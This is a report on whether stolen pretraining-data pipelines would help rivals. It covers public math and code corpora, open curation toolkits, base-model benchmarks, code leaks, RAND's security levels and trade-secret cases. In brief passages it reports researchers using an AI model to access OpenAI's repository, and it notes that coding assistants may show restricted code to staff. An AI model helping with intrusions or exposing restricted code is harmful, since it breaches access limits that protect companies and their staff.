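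Nvidia's other evidence is weaker. The paper's headline results include a 14.3-point gain over FineMath on MBPP+, a version of the MBPP programming exercises with more thorough checks. But FineMath-3+ scored 1.4 points higher on ordinary MBPP, so the gain looks more like a quirk of the test than a difference in programming ability. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade how well each corpus preserved the equations on 100 shared pages, and theirs came first with 2.55 out of 3. But the judge's reference text came from Lynx, which gave their pipeline an advantage.

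The choice of pages probably mattered even more than the equations. FineMath used OpenWebMath's extractor, yet a model trained on its strictest version scored twice as high on GSM8K and six times as high on MATH as one trained on InfiMM-WebMath. Ben Allal and colleagues also improved InfiMM-WebMath by filtering its pages with their classifier. They had noticed that the older corpora contained too many advanced academic papers and too few worked solutions. Their prompt asked for the kind of page that helps on GSM8K and MATH, so a model meant to help research mathematicians might need a different selection.

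The step that DeepSeek gave to human annotators can be done without them. InfiMM-WebMath used an open model's grades instead, and FineMath used a simple count of good pages per site.

### Code from public repositories

Code is easier to find than mathematics because so much of it is on one website, GitHub. Synced (2022) reported that by late 2022 BigCode, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had used only permissively licensed code to match Codex, an early closed model that OpenAI had described the year before.

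The Stack v2 has been the standard open code corpus since 2024. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that it contains about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages. Most of it comes from Software Heritage, an archive of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also describes a set of pull requests. RefineCode, built for the open model OpenCoder, is about the same size but was cleaned with more than 130 rules and includes web pages about code.

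Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, compared these corpora with their own. They took a partly trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on 10 billion more tokens from each:

| Corpus | Tokens available (billions) | Python exercises (EvalPlus) | Exercises in several languages (MultiPL-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 | 900 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| RefineCode | 960 | 25.2 | 16.8 |
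| The Stack v3 | 4,900 | 25.4 | 17.3 |
| Stack-Edu | 125 | 27.1 | 17.3 |
| UltraData-Code, selected files | 400 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| Half selected files, half synthetic exercises | 400 + 150 | 39.8 | 28.5 |

RefineCode beats The Stack v2 by 7 points on Python, which suggests that cleaning matters a lot even when the raw code is much the same. Stack-Edu is Hugging Face's selection of educational files from the data behind The Stack v2, made with the same method as FineWeb-Edu. Tu and colleagues got the biggest gain from selection by looking for files containing algorithms. Their selectors also worked on a corpus they hadn't built, raising the average from 29.0 to 41.9 when applied to the Python part of The Stack v3.

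But these tests are short programming exercises, and a file that implements an algorithm looks a lot like the answer to one. Only 3.7 percent of the Python files were mainly algorithms, while over half were tools and utilities. A lab that wants its model to repair large programs might lose useful training data by discarding most of the tools and utilities.

The same study shows that one piece of a recipe may not work on its own. ByteDance published the prompt it used to grade code quality for Seed-Coder, its family of coding models. Tu and colleagues trained a scorer on grades from that prompt, but 92 percent of the Python data passed their threshold. Used alone, this filter scored 24.0, slightly below the 25.2 for unselected code. It helped when they combined it with the other filters, so someone who had only the prompt would still have had to work out how to use it.

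### Where public code runs out

Size is no longer the main obstacle to rebuilding a code corpus. In July 2026, Hugging Face released The Stack v3. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that its training version holds 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories. Reflection trained Beam on 3.65 trillion unique tokens of code. The two counts use different tokenizers, and Beam's code went through stricter filters, but a rival with good filters would have plenty of code to start from.

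Other limits matter more:

- History and discussion. The Stack v3 has one snapshot of each repository, without its past versions, issue threads or pull requests. A model trained on it sees the repaired program but not the bug report or the change that fixed it. Most of this material is public on GitHub, so a rival could collect it, but it would have to run its own crawl.
- Licenses. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* excludes files under restrictive licenses and keeps those for which it found no license, although such files grant nobody a right to reuse them. In BigCode's early experiments, training on code under all licenses gave much better results than the permissive part alone. Anyone willing to ignore licenses can have that advantage without stealing anything from a lab.
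- Private repositories. How much companies' internal code would add is unknown, because no open project can run the experiment.
- Recent code. The snapshot ends in August 2025 and presumably contains a lot of code that models wrote.

Labs that keep their data private have made some of the gaps easier to fill by releasing their models. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used two Qwen models to write out solutions and to translate code from other programming languages into Python.

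### What stealing DeepSeek's files would have saved

A rival that copied DeepSeek's pipeline in February 2024 would have had a corpus of that quality roughly a year before the public did. It could have taken only the list of 35.5 million page addresses, which at 80 bytes each would fill less than 3 gigabytes, and fetched the text from Common Crawl, which is open to anyone. Nvidia's team did this with public lists. When a corpus is mined from public pages, a list of their addresses is nearly as good as the corpus and far easier to steal.

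A stolen copy would also have saved the rival from mistakes that a written description doesn't prevent, because working code contains fixes whether or not anyone documented them. Shao and colleagues gave their fastText settings in full, and MegaMath's team reused them. But the team's first classifier worked well only on the single snapshot used to develop it, and got worse across all 99. The team had missed the problem because its usual test gave F1 scores above 90 percent. On text from other sources the score was 81.8, and better text preparation and training examples raised it to 98.8. Similarly, ByteDance's team raised its classifier's accuracy on a set of geometry problems from 49 to 72 percent with changes such as replacing every number with a placeholder.

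Published code can contain errors too. While building The Stack v3, Hugging Face found that a bug in the code for The Stack v2 had discarded more files than intended. Anyone who reused that code would have inherited the bug.

A published recipe does not necessarily give rivals a lab's data quality within a year. The teams that managed it worked at ByteDance, Hugging Face, Nvidia and a well-equipped university, and each built on what the previous ones had released. A single company working alone from DeepSeek's paper would probably have been slower. Teams that tried and failed would also have had little reason to publish. Money was perhaps less of an obstacle than skill. Judging by the speeds of other teacher models, cleaning Nvidia's 230 million pages would take roughly 50,000 to 75,000 H100 hours, or less than $200,000 at $2.50 an hour.

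DeepSeek had also published its approach. If a lab keeps its approach secret, outsiders have to discover that as well as the details, so a theft could put a rival further ahead than it would have in DeepSeek's case.

Above all, mathematics and code are unusually easy to recognize and score. A simple classifier can find them by their equations and programming keywords, and a test can check a number or run a program. A team can't measure as directly whether it has chosen the right pages of ordinary prose, so a year's delay is more likely to be an underestimate for prose.

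## Open toolkits and fully open models as substitutes for stolen code

A rival can download a working data pipeline, because several groups have released their code. A few have also released their settings, the finished corpus and the models they trained on it. Stealing a lab's code would therefore help a rival only where that code works better than the public releases.

### The main toolkits

| Toolkit | What it covers | Best-known large corpus | What it leaves to the user |
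|---|---|---|---|
| datatrove (Hugging Face) | Extraction, rules, deduplication | FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | Mixture weights |
| NeMo Curator (Nvidia) | Similar steps, with fast versions for graphics chips, plus classifiers and rephrasing | Nemotron-CC, 6.3 trillion | Mixture weights |
| Dolma 3 tools (Allen Institute for AI) | Rules, deduplication, sorting by topic and quality, decontamination, mixing | Dolma 3's pool, 9.3 trillion | Web text in other languages |
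| DCLM's code | Extraction, filtering, deduplication, mixing, training and testing models | DCLM-Baseline, 3.8 trillion | PDFs and synthetic text |

Alibaba's Data-Juicer offers many separate steps for cleaning and mixing data. Li and colleagues mention it for its benchmarks on fine-tuning data, but preparing such data is a much smaller job than building a pretraining corpus.

Replacing the software is easier than choosing its settings, even when someone else has published good ones. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* applied FineWeb's filters to Arabic web pages in a slightly different order, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens from each stage. Average accuracy was 33.61 percent on raw text, 34.00 after about half of the filters, 33.65 after all of them, and 34.03 after deduplication. The total gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise. Someone using a stolen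 pipeline would have the same problem with any kind of text that the lab's engineers hadn't tested.

### Olmo 3's released pipeline

Olmo 3, from late 2025, has the fullest public release. It includes the data pipeline code, the 9.3-trillion-token pool, the 5.9-trillion-token training mixture, the training logs and intermediate versions of the models. It also includes a 150-billion-token sample for experiments that need little compute.

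The web part began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. *Olmo 3* reports how much each step removed after text extraction and how much of the processing time it took:

| Step | Share of pool removed | Share of processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length limits | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within a document | 12.5% | 31.4% |
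| Cleaning or removing single lines | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| English only | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Suspicious sentences | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers | 0% | 24.6% |

The first four steps removed 76 percent of the pool, and all the steps together removed 85 percent. Length and symbol rules made most of these removals in an eighth of the time. The classifiers removed nothing because they only attached scores for later use.

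These filters give the same result in any order, so the team saved money by running the slow language detector late, when only about a fifth of the documents were left.

Running the filters took 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost about $11,300, or 0.4 percent of the $2.75 million that the team estimates for training the 32-billion-parameter model. The $11,300 excludes text extraction, deduplication, PDF processing and all the experiments, but at that price a rival can afford to rerun the filters many times with different settings.

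Olmo 3 also has a public counterpart to Reflection's PDF system. The institute's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites. Text extraction and checks for language and spam left 160 million. Deduplication cut this to 156 million, a filter for personal information to 148 million, and a last set of rules to 108 million, which contained 972 billion tokens. The personal-information filter has to account for the type of document, since a name and employer belong on a research paper but not on a leaked bank statement. A stolen PDF system would therefore save a rival less work than it would have before this release.

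The pipeline searches for exact copies across the whole web pool, but it splits the remaining documents into 32 parts and looks for near copies only within each part. If the split was random, two near-identical pages had a 97 percent chance of landing in different parts and both surviving, and a cluster of 1,000 copies would shrink to about 32. This may be one reason the step removed only 24 percent of documents, while near copies made up about half of Beam's web text. FineWeb's experiments suggest that the leftover near copies do little harm, but a lab that can compare all documents at once can choose whether to remove them.

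Olmo 3 also had only 137 billion unique tokens of code, less than 4 percent of what Beam had, though Hugging Face's newer code corpus has removed most of that shortage.

Having the code helps even when the description is this detailed. The main text of *Olmo 3* describes extracting text from Common Crawl's WARC files, while its appendix refers to the already extracted text in WET files. The appendix is probably wrong on this point, and anyone with the code can check.

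### Two recipes from 2026

*CuraWeb* and *FLUX* both report improvements on the corpora that most teams use as baselines. For *CuraWeb*, researchers at the Chinese company Meituan trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora:

| Corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.07 | 47.16 | 8.19 |
| DCLM | 46.25 | 39.15 | 3.72 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.73 | 36.25 | 2.56 |
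| Dolma 3 | 45.30 | 40.56 | 3.80 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.26 | 28.02 | 3.64 |

CuraWeb still led DCLM by 1.95 points after a trillion tokens, so its lead doesn't seem to fade with longer training. But about nine tenths of the lead at 200 billion tokens comes from three tests: MMLU, a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K. The two corpora are nearly level on the other seven, so the best public corpus depends partly on what a developer wants to measure. Dolma 3 is newer than DCLM but had a lower average.

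The paper gives the exact values of its changed thresholds. For instance, the usual MassiveWeb rule drops a page when fewer than 80 percent of its words contain a letter, and CuraWeb lowers that limit to 26 percent. Its quality scores come from a 300-million-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's grades of 500,000 documents. Anyone could have bought those grades, so the recipe doesn't depend on a private grading model.

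*FLUX* describes a pipeline designed to keep more text and process it faster. Gowtham and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens. The model trained on FLUX data averaged 51.92 on nine tests, compared with 50.48 for DCLM's pipeline and 48.83 for FineWeb's. It matched the final DCLM score after 39 billion tokens, using 34 percent less compute. This makes it about 1.5 times as compute-efficient, measured by test scores rather than loss.

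The general gain is probably smaller, because one of FLUX's two classifiers targets these same tests. With 1-billion-parameter models and neither classifier, FLUX led FineWeb by only 0.5 points. The speed gain is easier to trust. FLUX's filtering code needed 47 processor-hours per terabyte, compared with 296 for DCLM's and 301 for FineWeb's.

Both papers cover models only up to 3 billion parameters. They raise the public baseline, but a lab that has tested its settings on much larger models still knows something a rival can't learn from the papers.

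### Models trained on public and secret data

By 2024, a public corpus could already substitute for a large company's private one in training a model of about 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter DCLM model, trained on a public corpus, with Llama 3 8B, whose training data Meta had kept secret. Llama scored 66 percent on MMLU and the DCLM model scored 64, and the two performed about equally across 53 tasks. Llama had taken 6.6 times as much compute to train.

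*Olmo 3* provides a broader comparison of base models, which are models before the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and reason at length. Olmo 3 and K2-V2 have public data, and the other three do not:

| | Olmo 3 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Code | 39.7 | 38.4 | 48.3 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
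| Multiple choice, science | 74.5 | 75.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Multiple choice, other | 85.6 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| Questions with open answers | 79.8 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 81.6 |
| Average of four held-out tests | 44.7 | 45.6 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 45.8 |

The last row is the most useful for judging Olmo 3, because its developers did not look at those tests until they had finished the model. In that row, Olmo 3 scores the same as Google's Gemma 3 and 11 points below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The other companies may have used the same tests during development, which would raise their models' scores.

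The row for open answers is less reliable. Gemma 3 scored 12.4 on CoQA, a test of reading comprehension through conversation, and Olmo 3 scored 74.1. Gemma 3 is certainly capable of reading comprehension, so it probably gave its answers in the wrong form, since base models are very sensitive to how a question is presented.

Compute explains part of the gap with Qwen. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, about three times as many as Olmo 3. Meta used roughly six times Olmo 3's compute to train Llama 3.1 70B and got similar results on the held-out tests. Public methods in late 2025 were therefore well ahead of what Meta had in mid-2024. Even comparing base models doesn't isolate the effect of web data, because Olmo 3's base training includes a midtraining stage with instructions and worked problems.

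Alibaba has not released a base version of Qwen 3 32B, so only the finished models can be compared. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of Olmo 3, scored 78.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with Qwen's 70.9. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Olmo scored 57.5 and Qwen scored 67.3. Training after pretraining can make up for a weaker corpus in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but it seems to do less for knowledge the base model never learned.

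### How far behind the public baseline is in 2026

The most recent comparison of large base models comes from Magic, a startup that builds coding models, in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It measured loss in bits per byte, which is lower for better models and doesn't depend on the tokenizer or on the form of an answer:

| Base model | Compute (10^24 FLOPs) | Private code | Recent research papers | Solutions to math problems |
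|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Magic's largest recent model | 1.63 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Among models of this scale, Nemotron 3 Ultra comes closest to having fully public training data. Nvidia (2026) describes the Nemotron family as having open weights, training data and recipes, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) announced 2.5 trillion new English tokens and 428 billion tokens of code. It is unclear whether the releases cover every source used to train Ultra.

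Nemotron used a third less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose data is private, but predicted code and papers almost as well and mathematics clearly better. That last result may partly reflect style. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the mathematics solutions, and training on a lot of synthetic reasoning would make such text easier to predict.

Magic also tested finished models on 400 private competition problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best closed model, solved all of them, while two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3, solved 65 percent and 27 percent. Pretraining data can't be the main reason for the whole gap, since Nemotron's base model was at least as good as DeepSeek's. Magic suspects that Nvidia's later training was weaker.

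One of Magic's own smaller models about matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on code and papers and was better on mathematics, yet after a short run of reinforcement learning it solved only 31 percent of the problems. A gap between open and closed models, whether measured in scores or in months, therefore reflects model design, compute and everything that happens after pretraining, as well as data.

### Have labs published most of what they know?

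Much of the evidence fits the view that published work already contains most of the know-how. The same steps appear in independent pipelines, recent public recipes differ by only a point or two, and Reflection took its method for repeating good pages from Olmo 3. Large companies also publish a lot. Microsoft says it shares technical details to encourage "a transparent and science-driven approach", and the blog post *MAI-Thinking-1* calls the data section of its report remarkably thorough, with details of collection, cleaning and mixing.

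Labs may instead publish only what they have outgrown. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that details about training sets were becoming rarer, even for open-weight models. Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI* reports that Reflection planned to release its weights but keep its datasets and full training pipelines proprietary, so it could sell services to companies and governments. Reflection has since described far more than that plan suggested, but it kept private the in-house classifier that beat DCLM's by a factor of 1.35. DatologyAI sells its rephrasing system, and *BeyondWeb* reports that models trained 2.7 times as fast on the system's text as on Nvidia's public synthetic text.

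The organizations that publish the most have unusual reasons to do so. Nvidia sells more chips when other people train models, the Allen Institute is a non-profit, and Reflection needed to get its first model noticed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less about their recent pipelines, so good public recipes are weak evidence of how far ahead those labs are.

Magic's results are the best evidence that a large unpublished lead is possible. Its recipe is over ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight base models, and Magic has not disclosed the recipe or the models' sizes. The gain came from tens of changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the training objective and the data. If data accounted for a third of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale, the data changes alone would improve compute efficiency by a factor of about 2.2. Part of the gain on code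 and research comes from specializing, because Magic gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sports.

That lead was also very new. By the company's own chart, its July 2026 recipe was about 21 times as efficient as its late 2024 recipe, slightly behind Nemotron 3's at 24 times. By September, its recipe was 505 times as efficient. Someone who stole the July version would have gained little over what Nvidia had given away, but the September version would have been much more valuable.

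For filtering ordinary English web pages, open tools seem to be a good substitute for stolen code. Public teams have tested most of the obvious choices, so a secret method that doubled the value of the same pages would be surprising. A developer is more likely to have a hidden lead in synthetic data and in settings for very large models, because outsiders can rarely afford the experiments.

### What a lab's codebase would add

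A thief would get settings that had already worked in a large training run. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help large ones. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to its 32-billion-parameter model. Public papers rarely show which of their settings would still work at the size of Beam.

The code would also contain fixes for failures in other people's software. When Magic compared open models, it found that parts of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, had problems on recent Nvidia chips. Labs use programs like these to grade and rephrase text. Unlike a crash, an error that slightly changes the output could lower the quality of a trillion tokens before anyone noticed.

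Much of the rest would be hard to run outside the company:

- The code would look for its data in the lab's own storage, under names that mean nothing elsewhere.
- It would send jobs to the lab's own systems. Reflection, for instance, assigns work to its graphics chips with an internal scheduler, and takes into account how the machines are connected.
- Steps that grade or rewrite text would call private models, which the thief would have to replace and test again.
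- Batch sizes and memory limits would suit one kind of chip.

Open toolkits don't have most of these ties because they are built for outside users. A thief would often do best to move the thresholds, prompts, classifiers and mixture weights from a stolen pipeline into datatrove or the Dolma tools. The thief would need to port the rest of the codebase only for jobs that the open tools handle badly, such as finding near-duplicates across the whole corpus at once or checking synthetic programming problems.

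## How pipeline know-how leaks and how labs guard it

Pipeline know-how can leave a lab through copied repositories, departing staff, contractors and vendors, court documents, publications and conversation. There are recent examples of all six, but most involve other kinds of AI know-how.

### Copied repositories and a breached vendor

Between July and October 2026, news outlets reported on four cases involving AI companies' source code:

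- Suno, which makes a music generator. A hacker obtained code that reportedly details how Suno scraped millions of songs, according to Holt (2026), in *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Suno says the breach took place in November 2025 and compromised no sensitive personal information.
- OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reported on researchers who got in with the help of Anthropic's model.
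- Mistral, a French model developer. Someone offered code for sale that looked a lot like material from a leak in May. Mistral denied a new breach, as Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported.
- Meta. Hackers used stolen credentials to enter its GitHub repositories and took source code and the personal data of 1,500 people, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*.

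It is unclear whether the code from OpenAI, Mistral or Meta had anything to do with pretraining data. Suno's is the clearest example of leaked data-collection code. It is probably more useful to a record company as evidence in court than to a rival, who would learn little from seeing how Suno downloaded songs.

A lab's suppliers can also lose its secrets. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade training data for AI companies. According to ajing, a personal blog that summarizes public reports, thieves claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor in March 2026. The material included Mercor's own source code, along with tasks, grading criteria and preference data it had produced for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. A blog is weaker evidence than court papers or established news, so some of these details may be wrong.

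The Mercor material concerns later stages of training, so it would not show how any of these labs choose web pages. But grading criteria, much like the prompt for a judge model, define what a lab considers good. One set of criteria reportedly existed in at least 12 dated versions, which would show a rival how the lab had refined it. Several labs used Mercor, so a single breach could expose all of them.

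### The engineer who left xAI

The best-documented case involves a departing employee. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares, and three days later he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files.

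The complaint describes the files in very general terms, such as "cutting-edge AI technologies". xAI was more specific in an amended complaint it filed in October in a separate suit against OpenAI. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI listed the full source code of its model Grok, including training processes and tokenization methods, as well as data center designs and supplier prices. xAI did not list a data pipeline, but a full copy of the company's code would probably include one.

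None of these cases clearly shows the theft of a frontier lab's pretraining pipeline, though the xAI case comes close. The public record is also incomplete, because a lab may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it.

xAI said the files could save competitors billions of dollars and years of engineering. That estimate covers much more than data, and a company suing over a theft has a reason to make it sound large.

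### Conversation, courts and publication

Some know-how leaks without anyone copying a file. Federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Ordinary conversations are probably a bigger risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers are used to sharing ideas, and some former employees may not realize that what they know is a company secret.

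Lawsuits can force a lab to disclose its methods to an opponent. Anthropic, for example, gave a spreadsheet of its data mixtures to the authors suing it and later took it back. Courts can restrict who sees such material, but each lawyer or expert witness given access adds to the risk of a leak.

Publication has probably released more pipeline know-how than all of these incidents combined. It can also reveal more than a company intends, because published code often contains details that the paper leaves out or gets wrong, as happened with RegMix.

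### RAND's five levels of protection

For RAND's study, published on July 20, 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco. The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain a secret, most of which come from RAND's earlier work on protecting model weights. Six are new, including questioning employees in casual conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

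The experts considered human sources the biggest threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because doing so depends more on a company's mistakes than on an attacker's skill. AI coding assistants are a newer risk. An assistant that can read the whole codebase may show restricted code to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

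Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person working for several days | $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers and networks |
| 2 | One professional working for several weeks | $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for departing staff |
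| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal compartments, logs of transfers between them, no personal devices |
| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year | $10 million | Separate encryption keys, approval by two people, traceable copies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years | $1 billion | Isolated and shielded buildings, no remote work |

The main principle is to divide secrets into compartments and give people access only to the ones they need, so that one theft exposes only part of what the lab knows. One of RAND's examples is to separate methods of processing training data from new model designs.

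### Keeping a data team apart from a training team

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing. Dr. Chen, on the data curation team, needs to know how this training recipe's efficiency depends on the data, so that her team can decide what to prioritize. The answer reaches her in a different way at each level:

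- With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.
- At level 1, the company has secure logins, but any employee can open the training team's repository. Chen reads the full recipe there.
- At level 2, Chen can't open the repository. Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data.
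- At level 3, a researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system sends an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged information before.
- At level 4, two people have to approve the summary. Chen's copy has a hidden marker that identifies it as hers, and software restricts the export of any document she bases on it.
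- At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on training. An administrative office handles her request, and the summary travels on a physical drive between isolated facilities.

From level 3 on, a thief who broke into the data team's systems would get only the summary. To protect its data pipeline in the same way, the company would also have to keep most of the data team's methods from the training team.

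That would be hard with pretraining data, because data teams choose their settings by training models, and the best settings can depend on the learning rate and model size. A data team that received only a brief summary of the training plan could easily run the wrong tests. Reflection also tests data and model changes together, so someone has to see both.

Mistakes and delays would both waste compute. If separation caused a lab to miss a 10 percent gain in compute efficiency, a training run the size of Beam's would need about 400,000 extra chip-hours. If a lab's data improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, as public corpora did, adopting every improvement a month late would lower its compute efficiency by about 3 percent.

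RAND's experts generally agreed on what the first two levels should include but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity. The answer probably depends on which attackers a lab expects. A lab could also restrict access to a few items without isolating whole teams. The engineers who remove duplicates don't need the judge prompts, and those who test mixtures can use each page's quality score without the classifier itself.

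### What trade-secret law protects

A lab can sue someone who steals its methods. As Beck Reed Riden explains, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires the lab to show that it had trade secrets, that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret, and that someone acquired, disclosed or used them through improper means.

xAI's papers show what a company might offer as reasonable measures. They describe security training, background checks, confidentiality agreements, disk encryption, limits on who could open Grok's code, and monitoring for unusual downloads. Departing employees had to certify that they had returned everything. In granting a temporary order against Li, the court found that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim against him, which suggests that measures like these can be enough.

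Security measures that satisfy a court may still do little to stop an insider, and may fall well short of what RAND's experts would recommend. According to xAI, Li had access to components from across its entire technology stack. The compartments in RAND's third security level exist partly to prevent such broad access.

Trade secret law doesn't protect information that is generally known or that others can readily work out. When Reflection published its method of searching for filtering rules, it gave up any claim to that method, but the final rules and the judge prompts can still be trade secrets. It is less clear whether a threshold that a competent team could find with a few small training runs would qualify. A lab also has to identify its secret precisely, so a claim that a rival stole "our data pipeline" would probably be too vague.

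xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because it didn't connect OpenAI to the theft. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. Eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but under California law, having a trade secret is not misappropriation by itself, and neither is being likely to use it in a new job.

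xAI's early victory over Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that the temporary order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Because Li never worked there, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI used what he took.

Lin dismissed the revised suit on June 15 and did not allow another attempt. xAI cited a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him but failed to show that he revealed trade secrets in it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Lin also found that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. These findings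 make it hard to sue a competitor over know-how that may have been shared in a job interview. A lab would have a better case against an employee who copied files.

### Looking for a stolen filter in a finished model

If xAI's case had continued, it would have had to show that OpenAI used the files. Beck Reed Riden argues that this may be impossible without access to the defendant's internal records, which a company usually can't get until a judge has allowed its case to proceed. Courts do accept indirect evidence, and two earlier cases show what it can look like:

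- Speed. The self-driving car company WeRide accused former executives of copying its code for a rival, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them had left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.
- Shared quirks. Autodesk accused a competitor of copying its software. The competitor's products had the same odd behavior and bugs, and the court let the case go ahead.

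Neither kind of evidence works well for a data filter. A stolen recipe that made training 1.5 times as compute-efficient would make the thief's model look like one trained with 50 percent more computing, and outsiders rarely know how much computing a company used.

A filter leaves some traces in a model trained on the filtered data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, made a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages and better at predicting scientific papers. An investigator could look for the same pattern in a rival's open-weight model, but other filters that favor educational pages would probably produce it too. With a closed model, the investigator might not be able to measure how well it predicts text.

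An investigator could estimate two labs' mixture weights from their tokenizers, but similar weights would be weak evidence of theft, because the labs could have chosen them independently or used the same public tokenizer.

Other parts of a pipeline could leave clearer traces. Prompts used to rewrite training text can produce distinctive patterns, such as starting most math problems with the same word, and a model trained on that text may learn them. A parser that writes tables in an unusual format could have a similar effect. If a rival's model showed several such quirks, the evidence would resemble Autodesk's.

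RAND's fourth level includes "canary traps", false information that a company plants to help it identify a leak. A lab might be able to do the same with its pipeline by deliberately adding a harmless quirk, such as a rare but consistent formatting choice in the training text. This would work only against a thief who ran the stolen parser or prompts, since someone who took a few thresholds and used them in an open toolkit would not copy the quirk.

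### Which items are worth protecting most

A limit on outgoing data would protect a large corpus much better than a small file. Suppose a lab lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its data systems. At that rate, copying a 44-terabyte corpus would take 12 years. Copying the code and the classifiers, at about 3 gigabytes, would take 7 hours, and copying a mixture table and a judge prompt would take less than a second.

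This table gives a rough judgment of how well a lab could protect each item:

| Item | Who needs it | Chance of noticing a copy | What the lab can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture weights | Data and training teams | Very low | Change them as its data changes |
| Judge prompts and hand-picked test pages | A few engineers | Very low | Write new ones |
| Quality classifier | Mostly machines | Moderate | Train a better one |
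| Pipeline code | Most data engineers | Moderate | Replace any passwords in it |
| Experiment records | Data team, partly the training team | Moderate | Very little |
| Private tests | A few engineers and machines | Low | Write new tests |
| Finished corpus | Mostly machines | High | Very little |

Strictly limiting access to the mixture weights would probably not be worthwhile, since many people need them and a rival can find good weights of its own fairly cheaply. Restricting the judge prompts and test pages makes more sense, because few people need them and they help a thief make better classifiers in future.

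Experiment records are harder to protect because the data team needs to search them to avoid repeating failed experiments. They are also among the most valuable items, and a lab can't reverse the leak once a thief has learned which ideas failed. A reasonable compromise would be to let the team search all the records but limit bulk downloads, and to let fewer people see the results of the largest tests.

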